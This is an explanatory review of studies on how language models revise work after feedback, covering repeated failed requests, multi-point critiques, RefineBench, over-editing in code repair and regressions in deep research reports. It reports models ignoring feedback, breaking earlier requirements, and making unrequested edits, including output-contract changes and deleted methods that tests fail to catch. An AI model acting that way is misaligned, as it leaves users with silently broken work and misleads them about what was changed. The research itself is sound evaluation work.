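A positive gain means the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely. For requests to tools in a simulated office, the average gain was −17.4, and it was negative for all six models. On average, each token of the faulty request became about 2.8 times as probable as before. When the models had to choose among four requests, the probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

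The effect on what the models would write was less uniform. If they had always chosen the most probable next token, they would have repeated the faulty request exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which had rates of 27% to 43%. The rate was 3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and zero for the other two models, although the faulty request had become more probable for them as well.

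The models might not have understood the error message, or they might have been copying text already in the transcript. To separate these explanations, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the request had worked. The faulty request was still in the transcript, so any increase in its probability had to come from its presence there and not from the error message. The request's presence accounted for 83% of the effect. For the smallest model, 21.7 of the total increase of 23.9 appeared with the neutral message.

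The error message made little difference. With the office tools, it made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the faulty request again. In a second test, where three of the models repaired Python programs, it made a repeat slightly less likely, so these models did make some use of it. But the tendency to copy was far stronger. Language models learn to continue patterns in the text they are given, so a string that has appeared once becomes more likely to appear again.

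If copying is the cause, an instruction not to repeat failed requests shouldn't help much, and it left the probability of a repeat about the same. Replacing the faulty request with a short description of what went wrong, such as the tool's name and the fact that an argument was badly formatted, removed 76% of the effect. Deleting all trace of the attempt was the worst option Gumaan tried, producing 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the ordinary transcript. It put the model back in the situation that had led to the mistake, much as deleting the history did after a repeated first draft.

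A faulty document is harder to leave out of a model's input than a faulty request. To revise the leisure centre's notice, a model needs the original because it has to copy the five sentences that nobody complained about. The same tendency to copy could also preserve the wrong date.

Whether copying explains unchanged outputs in larger models is an open question. In Gumaan's tests, the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. A line through his results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and he warns against relying on it. Size can't fully explain unchanged outputs, since on the exact-length task Qwen3 8B returned an earlier draft in 66.8% of its first four revisions, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size, did so in only 2.4%.

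## Critiques that raise several problems at once

Much of the feedback in those experiments concerned one wrong answer or a single word count. When a critique makes several points, the model has more chances to miss one, and the points can conflict. If the leisure centre's manager asks the model to add the refund deadline, explain AHU and shorten the notice, the first two changes make the third harder. The manager can't send the notice until every point is right.

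### The arithmetic of several points

If a model satisfies each of n points with probability p, and the points are independent, the chance that it satisfies them all is:

P(all) = pⁿ

If a model has an independent 90% chance of satisfying each point in a critique, its revision will satisfy all the points 59% of the time when there are five and 35% of the time when there are ten. To satisfy all five points 90% of the time, the model would need about a 98% chance of satisfying each one.

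A model's success on one point is probably not independent of its success on the others, though. Suppose each critique has five points, and one model ignores every tenth critique but follows the rest fully. It satisfies 90% of the points and fully satisfies 90% of the critiques. A second model misses exactly one point in every other critique. It also satisfies 90% of the points, but fully satisfies only 50% of the critiques. These are the two extremes, so a model that satisfies 90% of the points could fully satisfy anywhere from 50% to 90% of the critiques.

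Failures to address different points in a critique tend to occur together when a model returns its draft unchanged, or when several points depend on the same thing, such as the number of sentences. They are less likely to occur together when points conflict, because satisfying one point means missing another.

### Five attempts with feedback

Yen and colleagues' Seq@K protocol gives a model up to K attempts at a task. After each failure, the next prompt contains the task, all earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The score is the share of tasks the model solves within K attempts. Pass@K, the more common measure, also allows K attempts, but the model starts each one afresh, without feedback.

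The study covers 16 models and seven sets of tasks. The table shows four of the models on 40 programming tasks from HumanEval Pro, with five attempts each. "Failed tests" means the feedback showed up to two of the tests the program had failed, usually with the expected and actual results. The last column also includes a second set of programming tasks.

| Model | Solved with independent retries | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests | Revisions identical to the previous attempt |
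|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% | 48% |

The four models are within 11 percentage points of each other when they retry independently, but more than 50 points apart when they are shown the failed tests. Across 26 pairings of a model with a set of non-coding tasks, the gain from independent retries had almost no correlation with the gain from feedback (−0.08). A model's score without feedback is therefore a poor guide to how much feedback will improve that score.

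One of the identical resubmissions came from a task with a mistake. The tests called a function named "any_account_below_zero", but the task never mentioned that name, so a model could learn it only from the feedback. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code three times. On its fourth attempt, it described the mismatch as a copy-paste error in the task but kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first.

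Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5's labels to measure how much of the feedback each revision satisfied, leaving out faulty programming tasks and feedback with no valid request. Of the remaining 842 revisions, from four sets of tasks, 186 (22%) satisfied none of the requests, 289 (34%) fully or partly satisfied at least one but did not fully satisfy all of them, and 367 (44%) fully satisfied every request.

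In one failure, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was instructed to decline questions about anything else. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. It received feedback that it should have declined. In each revision, it kept arguing that painting still matters and changed only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. All five attempts failed for the same reason. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback on this task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

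The 44% is a share of revisions, and tasks that the model keeps failing take more revisions than tasks it solves quickly. Suppose a model solves eight out of ten tasks on its first revision and fails four revisions on each of the other two. Only 8 of its 16 revisions succeed, or 50%, although it solves 80% of the tasks.

### Fixing every point and still failing

Many of the revisions that satisfied every request still failed the task, particularly in instruction following and domain reasoning, where a response must meet every requirement on a list. Yen and colleagues attribute this mainly to regressions.

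In one domain reasoning task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems, and its review had to meet 18 requirements. It wrote its own critiques with access to the rubric. The table shows the four requirements it failed at least once.

| Requirement | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag damaging generalisations about groups | Failed | Met | Failed | Failed | Met |
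| Flag discriminatory interview questions | Failed | Failed | Met | Met | Met |
| Don't rewrite content with serious ethical problems | Failed | Failed | Met | Met | Failed |
| Use the three set status labels | Failed | Failed | Failed | Met | Met |

By the fourth attempt, the generalisations were the only problem left. The fifth attempt fixed them but failed a different requirement, because it proposed new wording for material that the model was supposed to refer to someone else. Some of the change in results may come from the grader, which was more lenient about the labels in later attempts.

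Even with a low regression rate, a revision can often break at least one requirement when there are many to preserve. In the domain reasoning tasks, when the critic could see the rubric, five models repaired 73.8% of the requirements that their first attempts had failed and broke 2.1% of those they had met. If requirements were independent, a model with four failed requirements and 14 met ones would repair all four 30% of the time, keep all 14 intact 74% of the time, and do both only 22% of the time. A typical revision probably does worse, since the two rates come from the best later attempt in each run.

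A revision can also satisfy an incomplete critique and still fail. The programming feedback showed at most two failed tests, so revised code that passes both may fail a third. In the domain reasoning tasks, models whose critic had not seen the rubric repaired 36.8% of failed requirements, compared with 36.5% when they tried again without feedback. Those critiques may have been reasonable, but they made almost no difference to whether the models met the rubric's requirements.

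### Revising against a checklist

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the critique lists every failure. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist averaging 9.9 yes-or-no questions about the answer. GPT-4.1 grades the answer against the checklist, and the model being tested can then revise it up to four times.

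In guided refinement, the model receives the checklist items it failed, reworded as instructions. For example, "Does the response explain X?" becomes "The response should explain X". In unguided refinement, the model is told only that it should improve its answer if it sees room to. The table shows how often five of the 34 models met every checklist item.

| Model | First draft | After four unguided revisions | After one guided revision | After four guided revisions |
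|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5% | 8.6% | 54.6% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 43.2% | 69.7% |

The models barely improved without guidance, but the best of them met nearly every checklist in full when they received it. Small models still did poorly, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1% after four guided revisions.

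Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing the criteria. Lee and colleagues also gave two models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. After one revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro met every item 70.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 45.0% of the time, close to their results when they were told exactly what was missing. The gap widened in later rounds, and Gemini finished at 75.8% with only the checklist, almost 19 points lower than when it received a new list of failures each round. When the feedback covered only half the checklist, models fixed most of what it mentioned but still struggled with the rest.

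The results also provide a check on the assumption of independence. The next table shows how often each model would meet all ten items on a checklist if they were independent, based on the share of items it met after one guided revision.

| Model | Items met | All items met, if independent | All items met, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.6% | 71% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7% | 58% | 76.4% |
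| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.5% | 29% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.4% | 16% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 3% | 64.8% |

All five models did better than they would have if they missed each item independently, so their failures were concentrated in fewer answers. This was most extreme for GPT-5, whose incomplete answers met only about 16% of their items on average. Those answers seem to have been cut short or missing, rather than to have left out a point or two. The researchers limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens, which may have caused this. Claude's incomplete answers met about 81% of their items, so they typically lacked one or two out of ten.

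The near-perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, partly because some checklist items contain the solution. One problem asks which of eight sets of species and traits are correctly matched, and an item on its checklist gives the answer as "1, 4, and 8", so a model that fails this item receives the answer in its feedback. GPT-4.1, which graded the items, also agreed with human experts only 90% of the time. Claude's score of 98.4% therefore means that it nearly always met GPT-4.1's standard, but experts might have given it a lower score.

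### How 44% fits with 98%

The two figures measure different things. Claude's 98.4% is the share of tasks it had completed after four revisions, while the 44% is the share of individual revisions that addressed all the feedback they received, with extra weight given to the hardest cases. The 44% also comes from a mixture of models, including one that resubmitted the same code about half the time.

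Studies with similar conditions mostly agree. In the instruction-following tasks that Yen and colleagues used, the feedback also gave a verdict on each rubric item. Seven models solved between 40% and 67% of 30 tasks on their first attempt, and between 93% and 100% within five attempts. In domain reasoning, seven models solved only 27% to 50% within five attempts. Most of these models received probing questions instead of instructions, and almost none of the first attempts had succeeded.

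Strong models can work through a long list of problems if the critique states each one plainly and they get several rounds of revision. They are much less dependable when they get only one. Listing the problems isn't always enough. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under many constraints, models received detailed feedback on each violation. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, every other model corrected fewer than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%.

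Newer models may depend less on being told what is wrong. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared three rounds of work with and without feedback from a grader. The version with feedback scored higher in 100 runs, lower in 42 and the same in four. GPT-6 Sol, one of the strongest models in the test, averaged 92% without feedback, which left little room for improvement, and 93% with it.

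### Which points models drop

No study seems to have directly tested which points in a long critique models drop, or whether the order of the points matters. Chen and colleagues came closest by varying the number of feedback points on a report. Otherwise, the best evidence comes from studies of first drafts, in which researchers varied the number and order of instructions.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints on a short text and had a program check each one. With eight constraints, the models met 41% of them individually but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent, raising 0.41 to the eighth power would predict less than 0.1%. Within a single model, failures on different constraints were in fact close to independent. One reason for the discrepancy is that the 41%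 is an average over very different models, so the formula can't be applied to it. GPT-5.5 met 80% of all its constraints, and Kimi K2.6 met 16%.

Models most often dropped constraints that they had to keep track of throughout the text. They produced the right number of paragraphs every time when that was the only constraint, but just 40% of the time across the whole test. For avoiding a forbidden word, the figures were 98% and 90%. With each added constraint, success fell twice as fast on structural constraints as on constraints about particular words or letters. If critiques work the same way, a manager who asks for a new date and for no sentence over 15 words should check the sentence lengths first.

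Some constraints also failed together. A text with the wrong number of sentences fails every requirement that depends on that number, so one mistake can look like several ignored points.

To test how models handle contradictory instructions, Vasileva included 444 impossible tasks, such as avoiding the letter "e" while using the word "telephone". In conflicts like this one, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one instruction banned digits and another required numbers that added up to a given total, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never reached the total. When points in a critique contradict each other, it may therefore be fairly predictable which one a model will fail to follow, though nobody has tested this on revisions.

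Order made almost no difference with up to 12 constraints, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect of position with up to ten. But according to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, models given 150 to 200 instructions violate late ones noticeably more often than early ones. With even more instructions, the errors spread evenly over the list again. When there are many instructions, most errors are omissions rather than failed attempts. Few critiques make that many points, so moving the most important one to the top probably won't help much.

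Asking a model to check its own work only partly solves the problem. In Vasileva's test, a second pass raised the share of texts that met every constraint by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) had more success with prompts that emphasised a formatting instruction and repeated it at the end, which restored compliance to 90–100%. But the reminder became unreliable when there were several instructions.

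Shorter critiques do not necessarily lead to better revisions. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), one model criticises web pages and another revises them. Pages revised from the longest critiques by the study's own critic averaged 54.0 on a quality score, compared with 38.5 for the shortest. The researchers did not control the length, so the longer critiques may have been better for other reasons. Critics trained in other ways showed weaker or less consistent patterns. Longer critiques can also lead to larger edits. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared four sources of feedback on websites. One source raised about 15 issues per site, while the others raised two to four, and it led to the largest code changes.

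People may have the same difficulty with long lists. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model sent peer reviewers suggestions for improving their reviews. Among the reviewers who made changes, those who received fewer suggestions were more likely to adopt them.

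## Over-editing in code repair

Language models can make large edits in response to requests of a few words as well as long critiques. The clearest evidence comes from code with planted bugs, where researchers already know a sufficient fix and can test whether the model's repair works. Any changes beyond that fix are probably unnecessary.

Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks of this kind from short Python functions in BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. They made one or two small changes to each function, such as turning "<" into "<=" or shifting a list index by one, and kept the broken version only if it failed the original tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the tasks need a change to one token, and no fix changes more than two lines.

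The critique is minimal. The prompt contains a description of what the function should do, the broken code and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." It indicates that something is broken but not where, so the model has to locate the fault.

### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One of the functions had an off-by-one error in a boundary. A one-line change fixes it and passes all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4's version also passed them, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60 that checked the inputs, converted their types, masked missing values and resampled a curve.

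Zhu and colleagues gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60, so fixing the bug didn't require rewriting the function. Newer models didn't always insert fewer lines than the ones they replaced.

The next table covers all 400 tasks. Excess edit distance is how much more of the code a model changed than the smallest fix would have, averaged over the repairs that passed. In the last two columns, the request also included the instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". All four models used reasoning. The bottom row averages 50 settings, many of which are the same model with reasoning on or off.

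| Model | Tasks repaired | Excess edit distance | Tasks repaired, told to keep the code | Excess edit distance, told to keep the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| Average of 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

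With the plain request, GPT-5.5 High's average excess editing was four times that of Claude Opus 4.7 High. For a function of median length (102 tokens), these averages would correspond to about 47 new tokens from GPT-5.5 and 10 from Opus if the models had only inserted code. GPT-5.5 also added the equivalent of about one extra branch per repair, while Opus added one in every nine repairs. Opus repaired more of the functions despite making smaller edits.

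### Asking for a smaller repair

The instruction to keep the original code reduced the average excess by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the added complexity by 26.6%. The pass rate also rose by 2.3 percentage points, possibly because a model that changes less has fewer chances to break something. Excess fell in all 50 settings, and the pass rate rose in 40.

The models that over-edited most also improved most with the instruction, but they still over-edited more than the others. GPT-5.5 High's excess editing with the instruction was more than twice Opus 4.7 High's without it.

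More specific wording reduced over-editing further in Qwen3-14B, the model on which Zhu and colleagues tried several versions of the instruction. Its excess was 0.123 with the plain request and 0.074 with the instruction above. It fell to 0.035 when they asked for the smallest possible patch and to 0.024 when they set a limit of three lines. The repair rate was one percentage point lower with the limit than with the milder instruction.

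The plain request may have caused some of the over-editing. Its wording is "fix and complete", but the function is already complete, so the model could take "complete" as an invitation to add things. Using only the word "fix" might have led to smaller edits.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* largely avoids this problem, because in its main test the models were told "ONLY fix the bugs. Make minimal edits." Each program had one to four one-line bugs. Precision is roughly the share of edited lines that the successful fixes needed, and recall is the share of bugs fixed. The table shows five of the nine models.

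| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking passed the tests most often, but more than half of the lines it edited didn't count towards a fix. The scores are somewhat low because the researchers removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. With those programs included, GPT-5.1 Codex's precision rises to 50.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 78.1%.

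When the researchers removed the instruction to make minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1 Codex's fell below 20%. Gemini's careful editing therefore depended heavily on that instruction.

A second evaluation gave newer models longer programs with bugs that spanned several lines. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a precision of 77.8%, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's repairs passed the tests more often than Opus's (84.3% against 75.8%), the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found. Which of the two repairs more programs seems to depend on the tasks, but GPT-5.5 made less targeted edits than Opus in both studies.

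Further attempts don't make the edits more targeted either. On 500 of the programs with one-line bugs, models could try up to three more times, seeing either only their failed attempts or the tests and error messages as well. They fixed more bugs, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower when they could see the tests and errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best among the systems given this extra feedback, with a precision of about 50%.

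### What the extra code does

To find out what models add, Zhu and colleagues looked at 530 working repairs that had an excess of at least 0.5, written by five models. GPT-5.5 drew up the categories and then labelled the repairs without seeing which model had written each one. A repair could fall into several categories.

| Pattern | Share of repairs | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
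| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | Adds broad checks and fallbacks | Handles JSON text, lists and single values when only one condition was wrong |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solves the task again instead of patching the code | Replaces a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changes the output or side effects | Writes a log in a different format |
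| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Adds extra plotting or reporting | Adds average lines, a legend and a grid to a chart |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Adds backup resources or data | Adds a built-in list of common words to ignore |

Contract drift is the most worrying pattern because it can be a regression that the tests missed. In the log example, the original function recorded processor use, one entry per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function collect all the entries and write them as a single list. The tests passed, but another program that reads the log line by line would probably fail. The 34.7% is a rough figure because five models that labelled a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on this category (kappa 0.40).

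GPT-5.5 had written 213 of the 530 repairs itself. Without them, the share with defensive checks falls to 53.0%, and data-flow rewrites become the most common pattern, at 69.7%. This implies about 81% of GPT-5.5's heavy edits added defensive checks, so the model seems especially prone to adding them.

These 530 repairs are also extreme cases, making up 6.5% of the 8,195 working repairs the five models produced. About a third of the working repairs changed no more code than the smallest fix did.

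Defensive checks were less common in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, perhaps because its models were told to make minimal edits. The researchers inspected patches that fixed every bug but contained extra edits. In 66.8% of cases, the model changed code that was already correct, for instance by renaming variables or reordering statements. Redundant checks accounted for 9.8%, and complete rewrites for 7.8%.

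### Could the extra edits be useful?

In a blinded audit of high-excess repairs, Zhu and colleagues found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the repairs on which the annotator reached a verdict (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). This partly addresses whether a large excess is a sign of careful work, as it would be if the extra edits were ones a developer might welcome, such as an unrequested check for missing values.

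The audit had only one annotator, so it can't show whether another developer would have agreed. It also covered only repairs with a high excess, so the 82.3% doesn't measure how common unnecessary edits are in ordinary repairs. The audit didn't test whether developers would have kept the additions, either. A check that isn't needed to fix the bug can still prevent a later crash. It may be worth having in a function that receives data from the public, but it is clutter if another function has already checked the inputs.

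Even useful additions take time to review, though, since someone has to read GPT-5.4's 60 new lines to find the one that matters.

Larger rewrites may also introduce more bugs that a small set of tests doesn't catch. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the researchers took 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own hidden tests. The four patches that failed there had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for those that passed. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is in the direction one would expect.

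### Why models over-edit

The difficulty of a bug doesn't explain how much models over-edit. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, models over-edited most, with an average excess of 0.353, on bugs in list slices (code that takes a range of items from a list), yet they repaired 87.4% of these bugs. That average may come from few distinct programs, since only three of the 400 main tasks contain such a bug. Wrong list indexes (0.244) and reversed sort orders (0.239) also led to large excess edits.

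Zhu and colleagues suggest that small bugs of this kind are ambiguous. A model can take a wrong index as a sign that the function lacks a check for short lists, and add one. If they are right, a more specific critique, such as "the slice ends one item too early", should lead to smaller edits, but they didn't test this. The tests and error messages in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* didn't improve precision, but an error message often describes a symptom without identifying the faulty line.

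Reasoning had mixed effects. With the plain request, it slightly reduced over-editing for most of the models compared, but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7 and made GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. With the instruction to keep the original code, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer to the original when they reasoned, while DeepSeek V3.2 moved further from it.

Larger models didn't consistently over-edit less. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 Coder models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions generally repaired more functions, but the average excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

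Models might also recognise a public programming problem and write out a solution they had memorised. To test this, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* rewrote the correct programs in a different style before planting bugs. A model that reproduced a memorised solution would have changed much more of the rewritten code, which would have lowered its precision. But precision rose by about three percentage points, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause of over-editing.

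Training seems a more likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues used several methods to train a small model, Qwen3 4B, to repair code. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the smallest fixes. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own repairs and earned a higher reward for those that passed the tests with fewer edits. The table shows the results, including each trained model's score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test. Before this training, the model scored 32.6% on that test.

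| Training method | Repaired, familiar bug types | Repaired, new bug types | Excess edit distance, new bug types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model could undo the bugs it had trained on, but it failed on more than half of the new ones and lost much of its general coding ability. Reinforcement learning kept the repairs small without causing either problem. Two other methods that also learned from the model's own repairs did about as well as reinforcement learning on new bugs, but their excess editing was roughly twice as large on average.

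When the researchers rewarded the model only for passing tests, its excess editing on new bug types was 0.189 instead of 0.050. That reward doesn't favor small edits. If AI companies train their coding models mainly on whether tests pass, this could explain much of the over-editing in commercial models, but the experiment can't show that companies train them this way.

The training used only planted bugs in Python, but it also led to smaller edits on real bugs in Java. The average repair shrank from 51.9 token edits to 35.3, while the share of bugs repaired barely changed (7.4% before training and 7.0% after). Because so few repairs succeeded, the size of the reduction is uncertain.

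### Whether tests notice extra edits

Most coding benchmarks score a model only on whether its code passes the tests, so an unwanted edit doesn't lower its score unless it makes a test fail. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) reviewed more than 150 coding benchmarks and found only two that use tests to grade general editing requests written by people. These were *Can It Edit?* by Cassano and colleagues and the newer *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses requests that developers made in their daily work. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur then checked what the tests in each would catch.

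EDIT-Bench has a median of four tests per problem, and for the typical problem those tests run only 40% of the code in the file. A model could usually break something in the other 60% without failing a test. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur could run 91 of the problems, and for 39 of these, the tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines. For about 23 of those 39 problems (59%), the tests wouldn't have detected changes outside the part that the user wanted edited. Their audit gives no such figure for the other 52. Across the whole benchmark, 56% of the tests checked only the edited code.

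In one problem, the model has to add dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly, also change the size of the network's filters, and still pass.

Models make unwanted changes of this kind. In another EDIT-Bench problem, the user asks for a new method that saves a table. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined answers from 12 models and found that five also deleted the existing method that prints the table.

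*Can It Edit?* has a median of 13 tests per problem, and they run nearly every line, so they should catch more damage. One weakness of the audit is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much of the labelling. Another is that the researchers didn't plant unwanted changes to see whether the tests would fail, which would have been a more direct check.

### From short functions to whole repositories

Ten-line functions are unlike most professional software. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes files of up to 1,222 lines, but it confines each planted bug to one block of code. Neither study covers changes that must be made across several files. Precision in the benchmark fell as programs got longer, so the results for short functions may understate the problem.

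Large projects usually have no planted bug, so the smallest fix isn't known. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, instead took patches that worked, undid one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They did this for 7,660 patches that 18 models had written as agents in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool.

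Most of the patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks based on real issues in public projects. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the issue. This ratio overstates the over-editing, because 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which many reviewers would welcome. Outside the test files, the models changed only 1.09 times as many lines. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's.

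But the comparison with developers depends on the check. A block can matter even if no test covers it, so the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts to compare how the program behaved with and without each block whose removal didn't make any test fail. They also counted a block as needed if it made the program behave like the developer's version. By this standard, 7.5% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 3.0% of the developers'. This check favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard, so it is still unclear whether agents over-edit more than people do.

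The researchers used scripts to check some of the agents' unneeded blocks and found that 89% of those changed what the program did, for instance by raising or suppressing an error. A reviewer therefore can't safely skip such blocks.

Over-editing looks milder here than in the study by Zhu and colleagues, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. The issues describe the problem in more detail than "What is wrong?", the agents could run the code, and many of the models are newer. Goel and colleagues also counted blocks, so a 60-line block counts the same as a one-line block. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, about 20% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded. Models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between the share of tasks solved and the share of code needed).

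Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. On SWE-bench Verified, only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from steps where the agent was exploring or testing an idea, while 83% came from steps where it was writing the fix. This fits what Zhu and colleagues saw in short functions, where models seemed to treat the extra code as part of a good solution.

Removing unneeded code afterwards is difficult. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each change and drop any they couldn't, the models found 35.5% of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they dropped was needed. Automatically removing every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests caught 67.3% of the unneeded code. However, more than half of the code removed this way was needed, and about 11% of the patches stopped working. Asking for small patches from the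 start may not help much either. According to Goel and colleagues, *Refine After Generation* (2026) found that such instructions barely reduced the size of agents' patches to whole projects, though they worked better for short functions.

No human reviewers have judged these blocks yet, but Goel and colleagues have prepared a sample of 80 for people to label as required or over-edited. The labels would show how much of the code that isn't needed to pass the tests developers also don't want.

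## Damage to the rest of a document during revision

If a model fixes the paragraph a user complained about but drops a fact three pages later, the user may never notice, because a report, unlike code, has no tests to rerun.

Chen and colleagues measured such losses with MR DRE, a set of 266 research questions with rubrics written by experts. Five deep research agents wrote a report on each question, received feedback and revised the report. A model judge scored both versions against the rubric.

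### Simulated feedback

The model GPT-4.1 mini played the user. For content feedback, a program chose one criterion that the report hadn't fully met, and the model turned it into a casual request of a sentence or two. In one request, the model thanked the agent for covering a particular gene pathway and asked it to add others. For format feedback, the model adapted one of 21 requests the researchers had written, such as adding a glossary or using more bullet points. In a third setting, the agents received only a request to reflect on the report and revise it, with no critique.

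Two of the researchers checked 50 pieces of each kind of feedback. They found that all 100 sounded natural, about nine in ten were specific to the draft, and 98% were concrete enough to act on. They also agreed that none of the format requests required a change to the content, so any content lost after format feedback should count as collateral damage. I would make a small exception for requests to rewrite the report for a reader with no prior knowledge, and others like them, where leaving out some technical detail may be reasonable.

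### How much the agents broke

The table shows how often the agents followed the feedback and what percentage of the criteria they had already fully or partly met scored lower after revision.

| Agent | Content feedback followed | Break rate | Format feedback followed | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 98.5% | 14.8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 85.5% | 27.8% |
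| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 91.1% | 23.9% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2% | 31.5% | 94.3% | 23.2% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 94.9% | 14.0% |

The agents followed at least 90% of the feedback in every setting but one, but their revisions also did worse on some of the criteria their earlier drafts had met. The share of those criteria that got worse, called the break rate, averaged about 31% after content feedback and 21% after format feedback. At the 31% rate, an agent whose report met 13 criteria would typically do worse on four of them while adding the one thing the user wanted. After content feedback, average coverage of the rubric fell by 5 to 10 percentage points for every agent except DR Tulu, whose coverage barely changed.

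According to the paper's abstract, agents regress on 16–28% of earlier content. The abstract doesn't explain this range, but it matches the agents' break rates when averaged over content feedback, format feedback and self-reflection, which run from 16.3% for DR Tulu to 27.5% for Sonar. Self-reflection lowers these averages because its break rate was only 13%. Since it involves no critique, the 31% and 21% break rates for the two kinds of feedback are better measures of how agents respond to one.

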